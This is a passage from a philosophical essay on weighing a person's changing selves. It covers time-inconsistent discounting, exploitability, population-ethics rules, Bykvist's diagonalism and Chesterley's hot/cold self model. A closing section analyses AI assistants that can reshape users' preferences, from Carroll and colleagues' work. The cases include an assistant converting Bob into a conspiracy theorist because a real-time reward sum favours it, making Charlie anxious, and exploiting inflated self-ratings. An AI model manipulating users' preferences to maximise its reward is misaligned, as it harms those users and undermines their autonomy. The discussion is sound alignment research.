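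Alcalá points out that such results assume the weights stay constant. He uses a distinction by Yoram Halevy between three properties that a ranking of dated payments can have:

- On any one date, postponing both payments by the same amount leaves their order unchanged.
- The rule for ranking payments by how far off they are is the same on every date.
- The order of two payments due on fixed dates stays the same as time passes.

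Any two of these properties imply the third. The trustee's average lacks the first, so the trustee has to give up one of the others. Using the same table every year keeps the second but loses the third.

Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal showed that a group can be consistent over time without a dictator if it gives up the second property and lets the weights change. If self $i$ has weight $w_i$ and discount factor $\delta_i$, its weight in the next period must be

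$$w_i'=\frac{w_i\delta_i}{\sum_j w_j\delta_j}.$$

In the example, the patient self's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64. The trustee then values a payment due in one year at 0.757 of its amount, so 14 next year is worth 10.6 today, and they wait for it as planned. After five years the patient self has 95 per cent of the weight.

Alcalá shows that the same shift can arise when members of a group save together and share consumption efficiently. This explanation fits people who can trade earlier consumption for later, but less well when two selves evaluate the same payments. In the trustee's case, changing the weights amounts to sticking to the plan that looked best at the start. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) raises a similar doubt about resolute choosers and asks why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control.

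### Whether exploitable preferences are irrational

A trustee who keeps using the same table of weights can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose the person is due to receive 60 next year and 60 the year after. Somebody offers to take 15 from next year's payment and add 20 to the later one. The trustee accepts because 20 × 0.53 is slightly more than 15 × 0.7, and the payments become 45 and 80. A year later, somebody offers 15 immediately in return for 21 from the final payment. The trustee accepts again because 21 × 0.7 is less than 15. The payments are now 60 and 59, which is 1 less in total than the person started with.

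Foresight doesn't help. The trustee will accept the second offer whatever happens, and the first still looks worth taking.

Ahmed uses a starker version, in which someone starts with 60 and 60 and ends with 50 and 50, to argue against Parfit. The connections between a person's present and future selves fade at different rates. Suppose that half their memories and a fifth of their character traits disappear each day, and that the two kinds of connection start with equal weight. A day's delay then multiplies the value of a good by 0.68 if the delay begins tomorrow, but by 0.72 if it begins the day after, because the connections that fade quickly go first and the rate of loss slows. Anyone who discounts by connectedness in the same way every day is therefore exploitable, and Ahmed concludes that they are irrational.

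Someone who discounts their future as Parfit suggests could escape exploitation if they became more patient at exactly the right rate as they got older. Ahmed asks why the length of someone's past should affect how much they care about their future. Pettigrew replies that a person's days are not all alike. Someone will be more closely connected to the next day's self on the day their first child is born than on an ordinary Friday they will soon forget. But he accepts that a person whose days are all much the same could discount as Parfit suggests and be open to exploitation.

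His main answer is that a person can be exploitable without being irrational. Suppose a friend has spare tickets for two musicals, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning you prefer *Hamilton*, but by the afternoon you prefer *In the Heights*. You might pay a little for the *Hamilton* ticket, then pay again to swap it for the *In the Heights* ticket, which you could have had for free. You would have saved the money if you had preferred *In the Heights* all day. But if your friend hadn't let you swap, you would then have ended up at the show you actually liked less in the morning. No other set of preferences would have served you better in every situation, and you had no particular reason to expect a chance to swap.

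Exploitability is also a standard argument against having incoherent probabilities, such as being more confident that somebody is under five feet tall than that they are under six. Pettigrew thinks that argument succeeds, because some coherent set of probabilities is sure to do better on average over all the bets a person might face. Calculating that average requires a fixed scale for scoring the results. A person whose preferences change has no such scale, because the morning and afternoon selves would score the evening differently.

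This is a good defence of people whose values really change. It works less well for the trustee, because neither self has changed its mind and the reversals come from the averaging. Both selves would rather have 60 and 60 than 60 and 59. If the trustee saw the two offers coming, they would want to accept the first and bind themselves to refuse the second, as a committed chooser would.

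## When a choice decides which later selves exist

Fernando's retired self will exist whether or not he opts in to the charity scheme, so he only has to decide how much that self counts. Aneri's choice between police and conservation work also determines which later self will exist. Pettigrew uses the same weighted average for both people, but in Aneri's case the average for each career includes a later self who exists only if she chooses that career.

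We can see what difference this makes by giving Aneri new scores on a scale that all her selves share. As before, only police work would change her values.

| | Police work | Conservation work |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri now | 2 | 6 |
| Aneri after joining the police | 7 | 3 |
| Aneri after going into conservation | 2 | 6 |

Neither later self can advise a person choosing between two careers, because each prefers the career that produced it. The Pareto criterion doesn't help either, since it compares how the same selves fare under two options, and here each option produces a different later self.

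Suppose Aneri adds up scores instead, with one present period and $n$ later ones, each scored by the self who exists then. Police work totals $2+7n$ and conservation totals $6+6n$. Police work scores 4 points lower now but 1 point higher in every later period, so it has the higher total once $n$ is greater than 4. With ten later periods, the totals are 72 and 66. Even if her present self detested the police, a gain of one point per period would outweigh the objection if it lasted long enough.

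Police work wins if her later selves together have more than four fifths of the total weight. In one of Pettigrew's versions, the officer scores police work at 18, and a quarter of the weight is then enough. He points out that people usually choose a career when most of their selves are still to come, so the later selves could easily have that much.

### Rules for comparing different selves

Adding up everyone's scores is the total rule in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different people in them. Two other rules rank Aneri's careers the same way. The average rule divides each total by the number of selves. The critical-level rule subtracts a fixed amount from every self's score before adding, so an extra self improves the outcome only if it scores above that amount. Aneri has $n+1$ selves whichever career she chooses, so both careers' totals are divided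 by the same number or reduced by the same amount, and their order stays the same.

The rules can disagree when a choice affects how many selves there will be, a possibility that Pettigrew sets aside. Suppose somebody can either have 30 more years that they would rate at 10 each or take a drug that gives them 310 years at 1 each, barely better than nothing. With one self per year, the totals are 300 and 310, so the total rule picks the long, drab life. Parfit called the equivalent result for populations the Repugnant Conclusion. Within a life, nobody can complain that the benefits went to somebody else, but the drab life still looks like the worse choice.

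The average rule ranks the excellent life higher, with an average of 10 against 1. But suppose the person could follow the 30 excellent years with 20 more at 8. The average would fall to 9.2, so under the rule dying before those years would be better, although the person would enjoy every one of them. The rule would also count another year at −8 as an improvement for someone whose years so far averaged −10.

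A critical level of 3 avoids all these results. The 30 excellent years count as 210, the 310 drab ones as −620, and the 20 extra years at 8 add 100. But a mildly pleasant year, rated at 2, now counts as −1. Fourteen such years count as −14 and one year of agony at −10 counts as −13, so the rule ranks the year of agony above the fourteen pleasant years. Lowering the critical level to 0 avoids this result, but then the rule again ranks the drab life above the excellent one.

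Another approach is to count only the selves who will exist whatever the person chooses. For Aneri, only her present self counts, and she prefers conservation by 6 to 2, however many periods follow and however much the officer would enjoy the job. This protects her from being outvoted by selves she has no need to create, but it also ignores the misery of any self she does create. Suppose a third employer offers a job that she now scores at 8 but that would make her wretched within a year, and she would score it at −50 from then on. Under this rule, she should take the job, because only her present score counts, and that score already reflects whatever concern she has for her later self, which may be very little.

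The rule also needs a test for when two options contain the same later self. Almost any decision, even one about where to live, changes a person slightly. If every slight change produced a different self, no later self would count. If only large changes did, Aneri's later selves would lose their say once her values changed too much, and somebody would have to set that threshold.

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, published in the 1998 collection *Preferences*, the philosopher Christoph Fehige argues that a frustrated preference makes things worse, but a new preference that gets satisfied makes things no better than if nobody had ever had it. He imagines painting the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and giving a woman called Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate gains a satisfied preference, but it is hard to believe that anyone has done her a favour.

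One way to apply this to Aneri is to measure each self's frustration by how far its life falls short of the one it prefers. If she joins the police, her present self falls short by 4 and her later selves by nothing. If she goes into conservation, none of them falls short, so conservation is better by this rule for any $n$. Turning down the third employer's job is also better, because the frustration of the miserable later selves would far exceed her disappointment at not taking it.

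But Fehige's rule has trouble with the value of staying alive. Someone might not care, for one listless evening, whether they live or die, even though living would bring them fifty happy years with an occasional disappointment. The rule gives the happy years no weight and counts the disappointments against living, so it favours dying that night. Most people want to go on living, and the rule would count that wish, but fifty happy years shouldn't depend on one evening's mood. The rule is most convincing when a new preference brings nothing except its own satisfaction, as Kate's does. It is less convincing for an officer who enjoys her work, because she gets more than a satisfied preference.

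### How one would have felt about the other life

The total rule uses only two of the four scores that Aneri's possible later selves would give, the officer's 7 for police work and the conservation worker's 6 for conservation. It leaves out each one's score for the other career. Bykvist argues that this is right, because a prudent choice should depend only on what you would think of each life while living it.

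Bykvist's main example is the choice between marrying and staying single, where each possible self would prefer the other's life. Someone who marries will become a perfectionist about marriage and find their own lacking. Someone who stays single will have easier standards and wish they had married. Bykvist gives numbers for choices with this pattern, which we can apply to marriage as follows. A positive number means the person favours a life, and a negative number means they dislike it.

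| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes if you marry | −2 | 0 |
| Attitudes if you stay single | 8 | 6 |

You will wish you had chosen differently whatever you do. But the single person likes their life and the married person doesn't, so Bykvist's view favours staying single. He compares the numbers on the diagonal, where each self judges the life it actually leads. Here they are −2 for marrying and 6 for staying single.

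This can conflict with unanimity. If the married person's scores are changed to 0 for married life and −2 for single life, and the other scores stay the same, both possible selves prefer married life. Yet the married person would be indifferent to married life, and the single person would still favour single life. Bykvist uses a case like this to show that two attractive principles contradict each other. The first is that a life is good for you if you would favour it while living it. The second, which he gives up, is that one life is better for you than another if you would prefer it whichever of the two you led.

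A more extreme case supports him. Suppose that after one choice you would rate both lives at −20, and after the other you would rate both at 20. Neither self prefers either life, so anyone who looks only at preferences between lives has to call them equally good, even though you would detest your life after the first choice and love it after the second.

Unanimity between possible selves can also produce a circular ranking of the options. For example, a student choosing between law, medicine and teaching might come to rank the three careers differently depending on which one they entered.

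| If the student becomes a | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Teaching | Law | Medicine |
| Doctor | Law | Medicine | Teaching |
| Teacher | Medicine | Teaching | Law |

The lawyer and the doctor both prefer law to medicine, the doctor and the teacher both prefer medicine to teaching, and the teacher and the lawyer both prefer teaching to law. If agreement between two possible selves always settled which of their two careers was better, the ranking would be circular and no career would be best.

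Bykvist also rejects judging a choice by the preferences the person actually ends up with. On that view, police work is right for Aneri if she joins the police, and conservation is right if she doesn't, so she would have to know what she was going to do before she could work out what she ought to do. A rule that she must choose something she would still endorse afterwards permits both careers, but it leaves the person deciding about marriage with no permissible option.

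McKerlie broadly agrees with Bykvist's solution. He thinks the prudent choice is to create whichever possible self would have more well-being. The two disagree about regret. McKerlie describes someone who is happy with their career but deeply regrets never having written a book that did justice to their best ideas, and he thinks the regret makes their life go worse. Bykvist replies that his numbers represent how people feel about their lives as a whole, so they already include how this person feels about having the career and the regret together.

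Subtracting extra for regret can also give strange results. Suppose you rate your life at 20 but would rate some blissful alternative at 100. If we subtract the gap of 80, your life scores −60 and counts as bad, although you favour it and the blissful life may never have been open to you. This is a good reason not to subtract for every better life a person can imagine, but it doesn't show that a single number can capture all the regret that matters.

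Bykvist's argument leaves out one of Aneri's difficulties. To keep his model simple, he assumes that people hold the same attitudes throughout any life they might lead. If Aneri did, her diagonal would contain only 7 and 6, and she should join the police. But she starts out with values that police work would frustrate, and comparing possible lives along the diagonal doesn't determine how much that early frustration counts against forty contented years.

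### Attitudes towards other times

Bykvist (2022) later turned to changes within a single life in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*. On his view, which he calls *diagonalism*, how good a period is for you depends only on how much you favour it during that period. Suppose that in your adventurous youth you rate your youth at 4 and your quiet old age at 1, and that in old age you rate your youth at 1 and your old age at 2. The ratings that count are 4 for your youth and 2 for your old age, so you were better off when young.

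Diagonalism gives the same answer whenever you ask. It also allows comparisons between two periods of a life when the person in each can't judge the other, as when a child can't yet imagine adult life and the adult no longer remembers childhood. And it fits the idea that nothing is good for a person if it doesn't appeal to them at all.

Attitudes towards other times can still matter to a whole life. Bykvist describes a writer who finishes a great work and falls into a coma just before it is published. Publication can't improve the writer's time in the coma, but it fulfils a lifelong project, and he thinks the writer's life went better for it. He treats this as a benefit to the life as a whole, not to any particular period. So Aneri's present dislike of a police career can count against the whole life even if it doesn't make her years as an officer any worse. Bykvist leaves open how much weight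 to give that dislike.

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, suspects that diagonalism is appealing because people confuse two kinds of attitude. You may love grapes now and know that you will dislike them when you are old. That usually means you would enjoy grapes today, and you have no wish for your older self to eat them. If attitudes towards other times are all like this, no self has preferences about what happens to the others, and only the diagonal matters. But your younger self might really care what happens in your old age. Moreno sees no reason to ignore that attitude when asking how well off you are while you hold it.

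She distinguishes two questions that are easy to confuse. Suppose your young self rates youth at 10 and old age at −5, while your old self rates youth at −3 and old age at 7.

| | Youth | Old age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young self | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Old self | −3 | 7 | 4 |
| Sum | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Each row shows how well off you are at one age, given everything you care about then. Each column shows how good one period is for you, as judged by all your selves. The life totals 9 whether you add up the rows or the columns, while the diagonal alone would total 17.

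Moreno applies this to creating a person who could have one of two lives, identical except that the second contains an extra period with an extra self. She says the choice depends on the extra column, which contains every self's rating of the added period. This seems incomplete, because the extra self also adds a row, which contains its ratings of every period. Suppose the two existing selves each rate the new period at 1 and the new self rates it at 4. The column adds up to 6, but if the new self rates each of the two earlier periods at −5, the total for the whole life falls by 4. The column is enough only if the new self has no views about the rest of the life, and people who change their values often have strong views about their past.

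Her distinction does help with Aneri. When Aneri scores police work at 2, she may mean that she would dislike doing it with her present tastes. The officer she would become won't have those tastes, so the score would give Aneri little reason to avoid the job. Or she may mean that she doesn't want her life to go that way, whatever she comes to think of it. This is a present wish about her future, and becoming a contented officer would frustrate it.

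### Being glad about a choice

People often decide to do something because they will be glad they did it. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examined this kind of reasoning in 2009, and Pettigrew discusses it using the example of Deborah, who wants a baby and is carrying a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She would much rather wait. But if she doesn't, she will love the child she has and prefer having that child to any other, so she will be glad she didn't wait.

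Pettigrew reports that Harman wanted to explain why Deborah's reasoning is bad when the same reasoning seems fine for someone deciding whether to go for a run. Pettigrew thinks it is faulty in both cases, because anyone who reasons this way ignores what they want now and compares the wrong pair of later scores. If Aneri joins the police, she will be glad because she will rate police work at 7 and conservation at 3. She needs to compare that 7 with the 6 she would give conservation after choosing it. She would be glad about either career, so she can't choose between them by asking whether she would be glad.

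The difference between these comparisons can matter even when the person has no present preference. One of Pettigrew's examples involves a bleak book and a frothy one, either of which the reader would be glad to have chosen. Suppose that after reading the bleak book, they would rate reading it at 2 and reading the frothy one at 1. After reading the frothy book, they would rate reading it at 9 and reading the bleak one at 5. They should read the frothy book, because they would then rate what they had read at 9, compared with only 2 if they had read the bleak one.

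Pettigrew assumes that Deborah would value the life she ends up with equally whether or not she waits, so her present preference for waiting decides the matter. This gives the right answer, but it depends on how she would value each life. Suppose she now prefers waiting by 8 points, and that caring for a child at risk would make her attachment 1 point stronger in each later year than it would otherwise be. With equal weight on every year, the sum would favour becoming pregnant now if she expected more than eight such years. The calculation counts the child's illness only through Deborah's feelings about it, but the most obvious reason to wait surely concerns the illness itself.

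In the opposite kind of case, people will regret whatever they do. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call such choices *self-frustrating*, and choices like Aneri's *self-reinforcing*. Pettigrew's example of someone facing a self-frustrating choice is Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel she has been planning for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards above what the novel could meet, so she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she never wrote it, her standards would stay the same, and she would wish she had.

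Pettigrew doesn't think regret on both sides creates a special difficulty. He imagines a laboratory cafeteria with two menus, each with a pill as the starter and a dessert. The first pill makes you love both lemon sorbet and chocolate ice cream, the ice cream slightly more, and comes with the sorbet. The second makes you hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and comes with the ice cream. You will prefer ice cream whichever menu you order, but you should obviously order the one that gives you a dessert you love. He adds that regretting the result doesn't commit you to thinking that you chose wrongly. After the first menu, you would rather have had the ice cream with that pill, but that was never an option.

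The pill example works partly because dinner is over before anyone can act on the regret. Someone who regrets marrying, however, can divorce. If their standards then relax, they may want to marry again, and a naive chooser could go back and forth for years, paying for each change. Aneri's careers are more stable because neither later self would want to leave. Anyone making a self-frustrating choice therefore has to consider what the new self will do as well as how it will feel.

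### Selves that shape their successors

In *Optimal Policy and Inconsistent Preferences*, an Oxford economics thesis, Chesterley (2015) models people who know that their behaviour will change their preferences. In one model, saving reduces a person's present bias. They come to care more about the future, which makes further saving attractive. Spending increases present bias, so the costs of spending come to matter less to them. Two people who start out slightly different can therefore end up on opposite paths, and spending everything at once is often one of the best plans by the spender's own standards. A person who expects to be forced into poverty might even spend their money early, because doing so will make them mind the poverty less.

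Chesterley's other model is a game between a cold self and a hot self. In each period the person eats some chocolate or abstains. Abstaining is worth 0. Eating is worth $u$ to the cold self and $u+h$ to the hot self, where $u$ varies randomly between periods. Eating makes the person hot in the next period and abstaining makes them cold, so the current self's choice determines which self chooses next.

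If neither self looks ahead, the cold self eats when $u$ is above 0 and the hot self when $u$ is above $-h$. A cold self that looks ahead knows that eating will put the hot self in charge, and that the hot self will eat on occasions when the cold self would rather not. So the cold self holds out for a larger temptation. The hot self knows that abstaining will put the cold self in charge, so it goes on eating when it no longer really wants to. Let $a$ and $b$ be the values of $u$ above which the cold and hot selves eat. At those values each self is indifferent, which gives

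$$a=\delta(V_C-V_H),\qquad b+h=\delta(W_C-W_H).$$

Here $V_C$ and $V_H$ are the values to the cold self of starting a period cold or hot, $W_C$ and $W_H$ are the corresponding values to the hot self, and δ discounts the next period. If $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the equations reduce to $a+b=-h$ and $\delta(a-b)^2-2(a-b)+2h=0$. The second equation is quadratic in $a-b$, so there can be more than one equilibrium. There can also be an equilibrium in which the hot self always eats and the hot self's equation no longer applies.

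For example, take $h=0.5$ and $\delta=0.96$. There are two stable equilibria, with an unstable one between them.

| | Cold self eats if $u$ is above | Hot self eats if $u$ is above | Value to cold self | Value to hot self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither looks ahead | 0 | −1/2 | 5.3 | 13.6 |
| Moderate equilibrium | 1/6 | −2/3 | 4.3 | 13.2 |
| Extreme equilibrium | 2/3 | −1 (always eats) | 0.7 | 12.5 |

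The last two columns give each self's expected total when it is in charge, measured by its own preferences. In the extreme equilibrium, the cold self refuses almost everything because one lapse would put the hot self in charge for good, and the hot self never stops because the cold self would hardly ever let it eat again. Both selves would prefer the moderate equilibrium, but whether they reach it depends on what each expects of the other. With these numbers, both would do better still if neither looked ahead. As with the cinema coupon, foresight makes things worse when the selves can't make agreements, this time because each self tries to prevent the other from existing.

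In an experiment with 148 Oxford students, Chesterley tested this model's assumption that eating something tempting makes people want more of it. He asked a randomly chosen group to eat one very small chocolate on arrival. He then gave everyone about 65 grams of chocolate, told them to have as much as they liked, and set them tasks on a computer. Those who had eaten the first chocolate did not eat significantly more overall ($p=0.633$).

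Among the 52 participants who were on a diet, those who had eaten the first chocolate went on to eat 8.92 grams more than those who hadn't. The average for all participants was 19.08 grams. The model predicts a larger effect for dieters, since people with the most indulgent hot selves have the most reason to restrict themselves. But the difference among dieters was only weakly significant until Chesterley controlled for factors such as how much people liked chocolate, and the effect on dieters did not differ significantly from the effect on everyone else. He calls the result suggestive. Because he chose who ate the first chocolate, the experiment also couldn't test whether people avoid a first bite to keep a hot self from appearing.

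Another of his results fits poorly with the idea that indulgence makes people care less about the future. Participants who had eaten the first chocolate were more patient about money. They would wait a week for a payment about 38p smaller than the other participants required. Chesterley suggests that the sugar may have helped them resist temptation.

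## What the aggregation rules tell an AI that can change the person

The hot and cold selves in Chesterley's model create each other through their choices. An AI assistant can also create new selves, and if its job is to serve the person's preferences, it needs a rule for which selves count. Carroll and colleagues published a model of this problem in 2024, based on the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In the standard model, a system acts step by step, each action changes the state of the world, and one fixed reward function scores the results. In their version, an action can also change the person, and every self the person might become has its own reward function.

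Let $R_\theta(s,a)$ be the score that self θ gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. A self can score any step, including steps at which it doesn't exist, so there are several scores for everything the assistant might do. Some of the rules that Carroll and colleagues compare use only one self's scores, such as those of the first self, the last self or a self whose judgement the developers trust most. The simplest rule that combines selves is the real-time sum, which scores each step by $\theta_t$, the self who exists at that step:

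$$U_{\text{RT}}=\sum_{t}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t).$$

The totals for Aneri's two careers were sums of this kind. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to maximising the real-time sum, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob initially has no interest in conspiracy theories. At each step, his assistant can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him keep or recover his original outlook. Bob's two selves score these actions as follows.

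| | Do nothing | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 10 per step, for a total of 100. If the assistant shows Bob conspiracies at every step, original Bob scores the first step at −100 and converted Bob scores each of the other nine at 100, for a total of 800. The real-time sum therefore favours converting him. With $n$ steps the totals are $10n$ and $100n-200$, so converting him scores higher if there are at least three steps.

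Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible selves and a permanent change between them. If the highest possible average score per step is greater after the change than without it, the real-time sum favours the change once the assistant plans far enough ahead. Making the change lowers the sum by a fixed amount, while the gain grows with every step. An assistant that planned only one step ahead would leave original Bob alone, but short-sighted planning causes other problems, such as favouring clickbait because it ignores the trust users will lose later.

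Pettigrew's weighted average doesn't reliably protect Bob either. Original Bob rates ten steps of conspiracies at −1,000 and converted Bob rates them at 1,000. One of the ten selves is original and nine are converted, so if they all count equally, the average is 800 again, compared with 100 for doing nothing. Original Bob would need more than 45 per cent of the weight to prevent the conversion.

If Bob really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he might score the first step much lower than −100. Over ten steps, any score below −800 would stop the assistant. But a longer plan would require a lower score, and if original Bob may adjust his scores to get the result he wants, converted Bob may do the same. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest would never end.

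Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want a nudge, but exercising would energise her, and she would then want the trainer to nudge her even when she was tired. They give Diana the same scores as Bob. Many people would want the assistant to leave Bob alone but would be less sure about Diana, and some would want the trainer to get her moving. No rule that uses only the scores can treat the two cases differently. This is a problem for welfarist aggregation in general, which ranks options only by how well off each self is in them.

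Developers could add more information to the model, such as whether what the assistant tells the person is true. Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further in *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper. They want developers to govern how an AI system changes people's preferences over time, instead of only trying to satisfy the preferences people have. They think a change should be coherent, rest on good information, involve no manipulation and be one the person endorses on reflection. Standards like these could distinguish Bob from Diana if the conspiracy theories are false and the trainer is honest about the benefits of exercise. Reflective endorsement helps less, because Bob might reflect for a long time after his conversion and still be glad it happened.

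Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant already knows every self's scores and how its actions would change them. In the 2025 kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, participants contradicted themselves within a single session, which suggests that those scores would be hard to obtain. Kanwal and Tran add that asking people what they prefer can shape their preferences. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the probabilities are identical. So an assistant may begin to change Bob just by asking him about conspiracy theories.

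### When both selves object

Original Bob and converted Bob disagree, so any rule has to go against one of them. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the two selves agree and the real-time sum still goes against both. As before, influence produces the altered self and doing nothing brings back the original.

| | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original self | 5 | 0 |
| Altered self | 25 | 20 |

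Each self prefers that the assistant do nothing, by 5 points at every step. Doing nothing for ten steps gives a total of 50. But the assistant can get a higher total by influencing the person for nine steps and stopping at the tenth, when there is no later step to gain from. The original self scores the first step at 0, and the altered self scores the next eight at 20 each and the last at 25, for a total of 185. If each self scores all ten steps, both rate this plan 45 points below doing nothing. The original self gives it 5 compared with 50, and the altered self gives it 205 compared with 250.

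Subtracting 20 from all the altered self's scores leaves 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influence, and doesn't change its preferences. The total for the nine steps of influence falls from 185 to 5, while doing nothing still scores 50, so the sum now favours leaving the person alone. Subtracting any number above 15 would have the same effect. The original verdict depended on where the altered self's zero was, as Aneri's choice of career did.

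An assistant trained on what people report could exploit the real-time sum if it found a change that makes someone rate everything higher. The sum would favour that change whether the person's life had improved or they had only become more generous in their ratings.

Two other rules are meant to prevent the assistant from choosing who will score it. Under one, each step is scored by the selves who would probably have existed at that step without the assistant. This protects Bob, who would have stayed as he was, but it fails in another example, adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. Without help, he would never pursue this ambition but would never lose it either. Every step is therefore scored by the Derek who still has the ambition, and the assistant keeps encouraging an unhappy poet who scores each step at −10.

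The other rule maximises the real-time sum but allows only policies that leave the person's preferences to develop as they would have done anyway. (A policy specifies what the assistant will do in every situation.) Derek and Bob are safe under this rule, but Diana stays on the sofa, and no assistant could help someone develop better preferences than they would have reached on their own.

### Giving every reachable self a veto

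Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that permits some influence without comparing one self's scores with another's. Let $E_\theta(\pi)$ be the total that self θ would expect from policy π if it scored every step, and let $\pi_0$ be the policy of doing nothing. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

$$E_\theta(\pi)\ge E_\theta(\pi_0)\quad\text{for every reachable self }\theta.$$

A reachable self is one that has some chance of existing under at least one available policy. Each self compares only its own scores, so adding a constant to all of one self's scores makes no difference. Doing nothing always passes the test. To avoid choosing to do nothing when something better is available, Carroll and colleagues also require the policy to be Pareto efficient among those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is a Pareto improvement on it across the reachable selves. Unlike the Pareto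 criterion for fixed selves, this rule lets a self block a policy even if that self never exists.

The rule protects the person whose two selves both object to influence. It also protects original Bob, because any chance of conversion would make him worse off by his own scores. But it forbids nudging Diana for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative and that doing nothing is often the only policy it allows.

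It does permit influence in the example of Taylor, who is stuck between two careers. An assistant can encourage Taylor to become a cook, encourage Taylor to become a teacher, or stay out of it. While stuck, Taylor would be happy with either career. A Taylor who became a cook would prefer cooking, and a Taylor who became a teacher would prefer teaching. All three think staying stuck is the worst outcome. The first three rows and columns of scores below show these preferences.

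| | Do nothing | Encourage cooking | Encourage teaching | Praise indecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor now | 0 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 10 | 3 | −5 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 3 | 10 | −5 |
| Taylor happily undecided | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Without the last row and column, encouraging either career passes the test, and so does tossing a coin between them. All three policies are also Pareto efficient, because the cook and the teacher rank them in opposite orders. Doing nothing passes but isn't efficient, since every self would do better under either kind of encouragement. The rule therefore doesn't determine which career the assistant should encourage. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers might look for a fair way to divide the gains among the selves, but that would again require comparing their scores.

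### More capable assistants and more vetoes

Now suppose an upgrade gives the assistant a fourth option, which is to persuade Taylor that keeping one's options open is the best way to live. This would produce a Taylor who enjoys being undecided. The other three selves consider this worse than being stuck, so the assistant may not do it. But the happily undecided Taylor is now reachable and prefers doing nothing to either career, so encouraging cooking and encouraging teaching both fail the test.

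Choosing among the options at random doesn't help, because any chance of a career makes the happily undecided self worse off, and any chance that the assistant will praise indecision makes the other three worse off. The assistant is therefore only allowed to do nothing. Gaining an ability that it isn't allowed to use has prevented it from giving Taylor help that was allowed before.

The same thing can happen whenever an assistant becomes more capable. A new ability may add a policy that every self welcomes, but it can also make new selves reachable, and each of them gets a veto over all the old policies. If the assistant could give people almost any preference, some reachable self would probably object to almost anything it did. Under this rule, the assistants least able to change people would then help them most.

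Developers could respond by removing the assistant's ability to praise indecision, so that the happily undecided self is no longer reachable and the two careers are available again. This seems reasonable for Taylor, but it gives the developers a good deal of power over the result, because the abilities they remove determine which selves can object. If they removed the ability to encourage teaching, for example, the teacher would lose their say. Carroll and colleagues avoid specifying which kinds of influence are legitimate, but somebody has to make much the same judgement when deciding what the assistant can do.

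Another response is to count only the present self and the selves who would exist under the policy in question or under inaction. Encouraging Taylor to cook would then pass, because Taylor now and Taylor as a cook both prefer it to staying stuck. Bob would still be safe, because original Bob would have a veto. But a disastrous change that the present self would welcome would face fewer objections under this version. Tests for nudges, discussed below, have the same weakness.

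### What counts as doing nothing

The test compares every policy with doing nothing, so it depends on what "doing nothing" means. Carroll and colleagues intend it to mean what would happen if the system didn't exist, but they admit that this can be hard to specify. A news feed, for instance, has to show its stories in some order. In one of their examples, the default is ordinary news rather than clickbait, because a site that ranked stories by users' votes would probably show ordinary news, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

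The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Suppose Bob's existing feed already shows him conspiracies, and the developers of a new assistant use that feed as the baseline. Converted Bob rates ten more steps of it at 1,000 and would rate ten steps without conspiracies at −1,000. He therefore vetoes any reduction in conspiracies, just as original Bob vetoed any increase when the baseline was an empty feed. The test favors keeping the baseline, even when earlier manipulation produced it.

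Inaction can also be a poor baseline for people whose preferences are already changing for the worse. If Alice is gradually losing interest in her health because of advertising, an assistant that does nothing lets this continue. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis make a similar point about parents in *Liberal parentalism*. Once a parent can intervene in a child's choices, not intervening is also a decision, and it need not be neutral. And for someone who has relied on an assistant for years, its sudden inaction might be a bigger change than anything else it could do.

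### Unanimity against the life one would lead

When both selves object, Carroll and colleagues think the assistant should respect the person's autonomy and leave them alone. The theory of prudence that Bykvist applied to the marriage case implies the opposite, because it counts only how a person feels about the life they actually lead. The person would rate each step of their life at 5 if the assistant did nothing, and nearly every step at 20 if it influenced them. On this theory, the influence is therefore better for the person, even though both selves object to it.

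This verdict depends on the two selves' scores sharing a zero point. If the altered self's scores of 25 and 20 express much warmer feelings about its life, the person has gained something that comparing preferences can't reveal, but if the altered self simply uses higher numbers, the person has gained nothing. An assistant that sees only the scores can't tell which is true, and it would have a strong reason to prefer the first interpretation if its developers rewarded it for high scores.

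The two views also address slightly different questions. Bykvist asks which life a person has most prudential reason to choose, while Carroll and colleagues ask what someone else's machine may do. A person who knows they would be happier as the altered self can decide to become it, but it doesn't follow that an assistant may make that decision against their wishes.

But another example from Carroll and colleagues shows that unanimity isn't always enough to make influence acceptable. Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than his target. His target is two, so he drinks one, and he scores his situation at −1. By making him anxious about dehydration, the assistant can raise his target to three, and he will then drink two. The original Charlie would score two units at 0, but the anxious Charlie who drinks them scores his situation at −5, because he is worried and still short of his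 target. Their rule still selects this policy, because every reachable Charlie likes it at least as much as being left alone.

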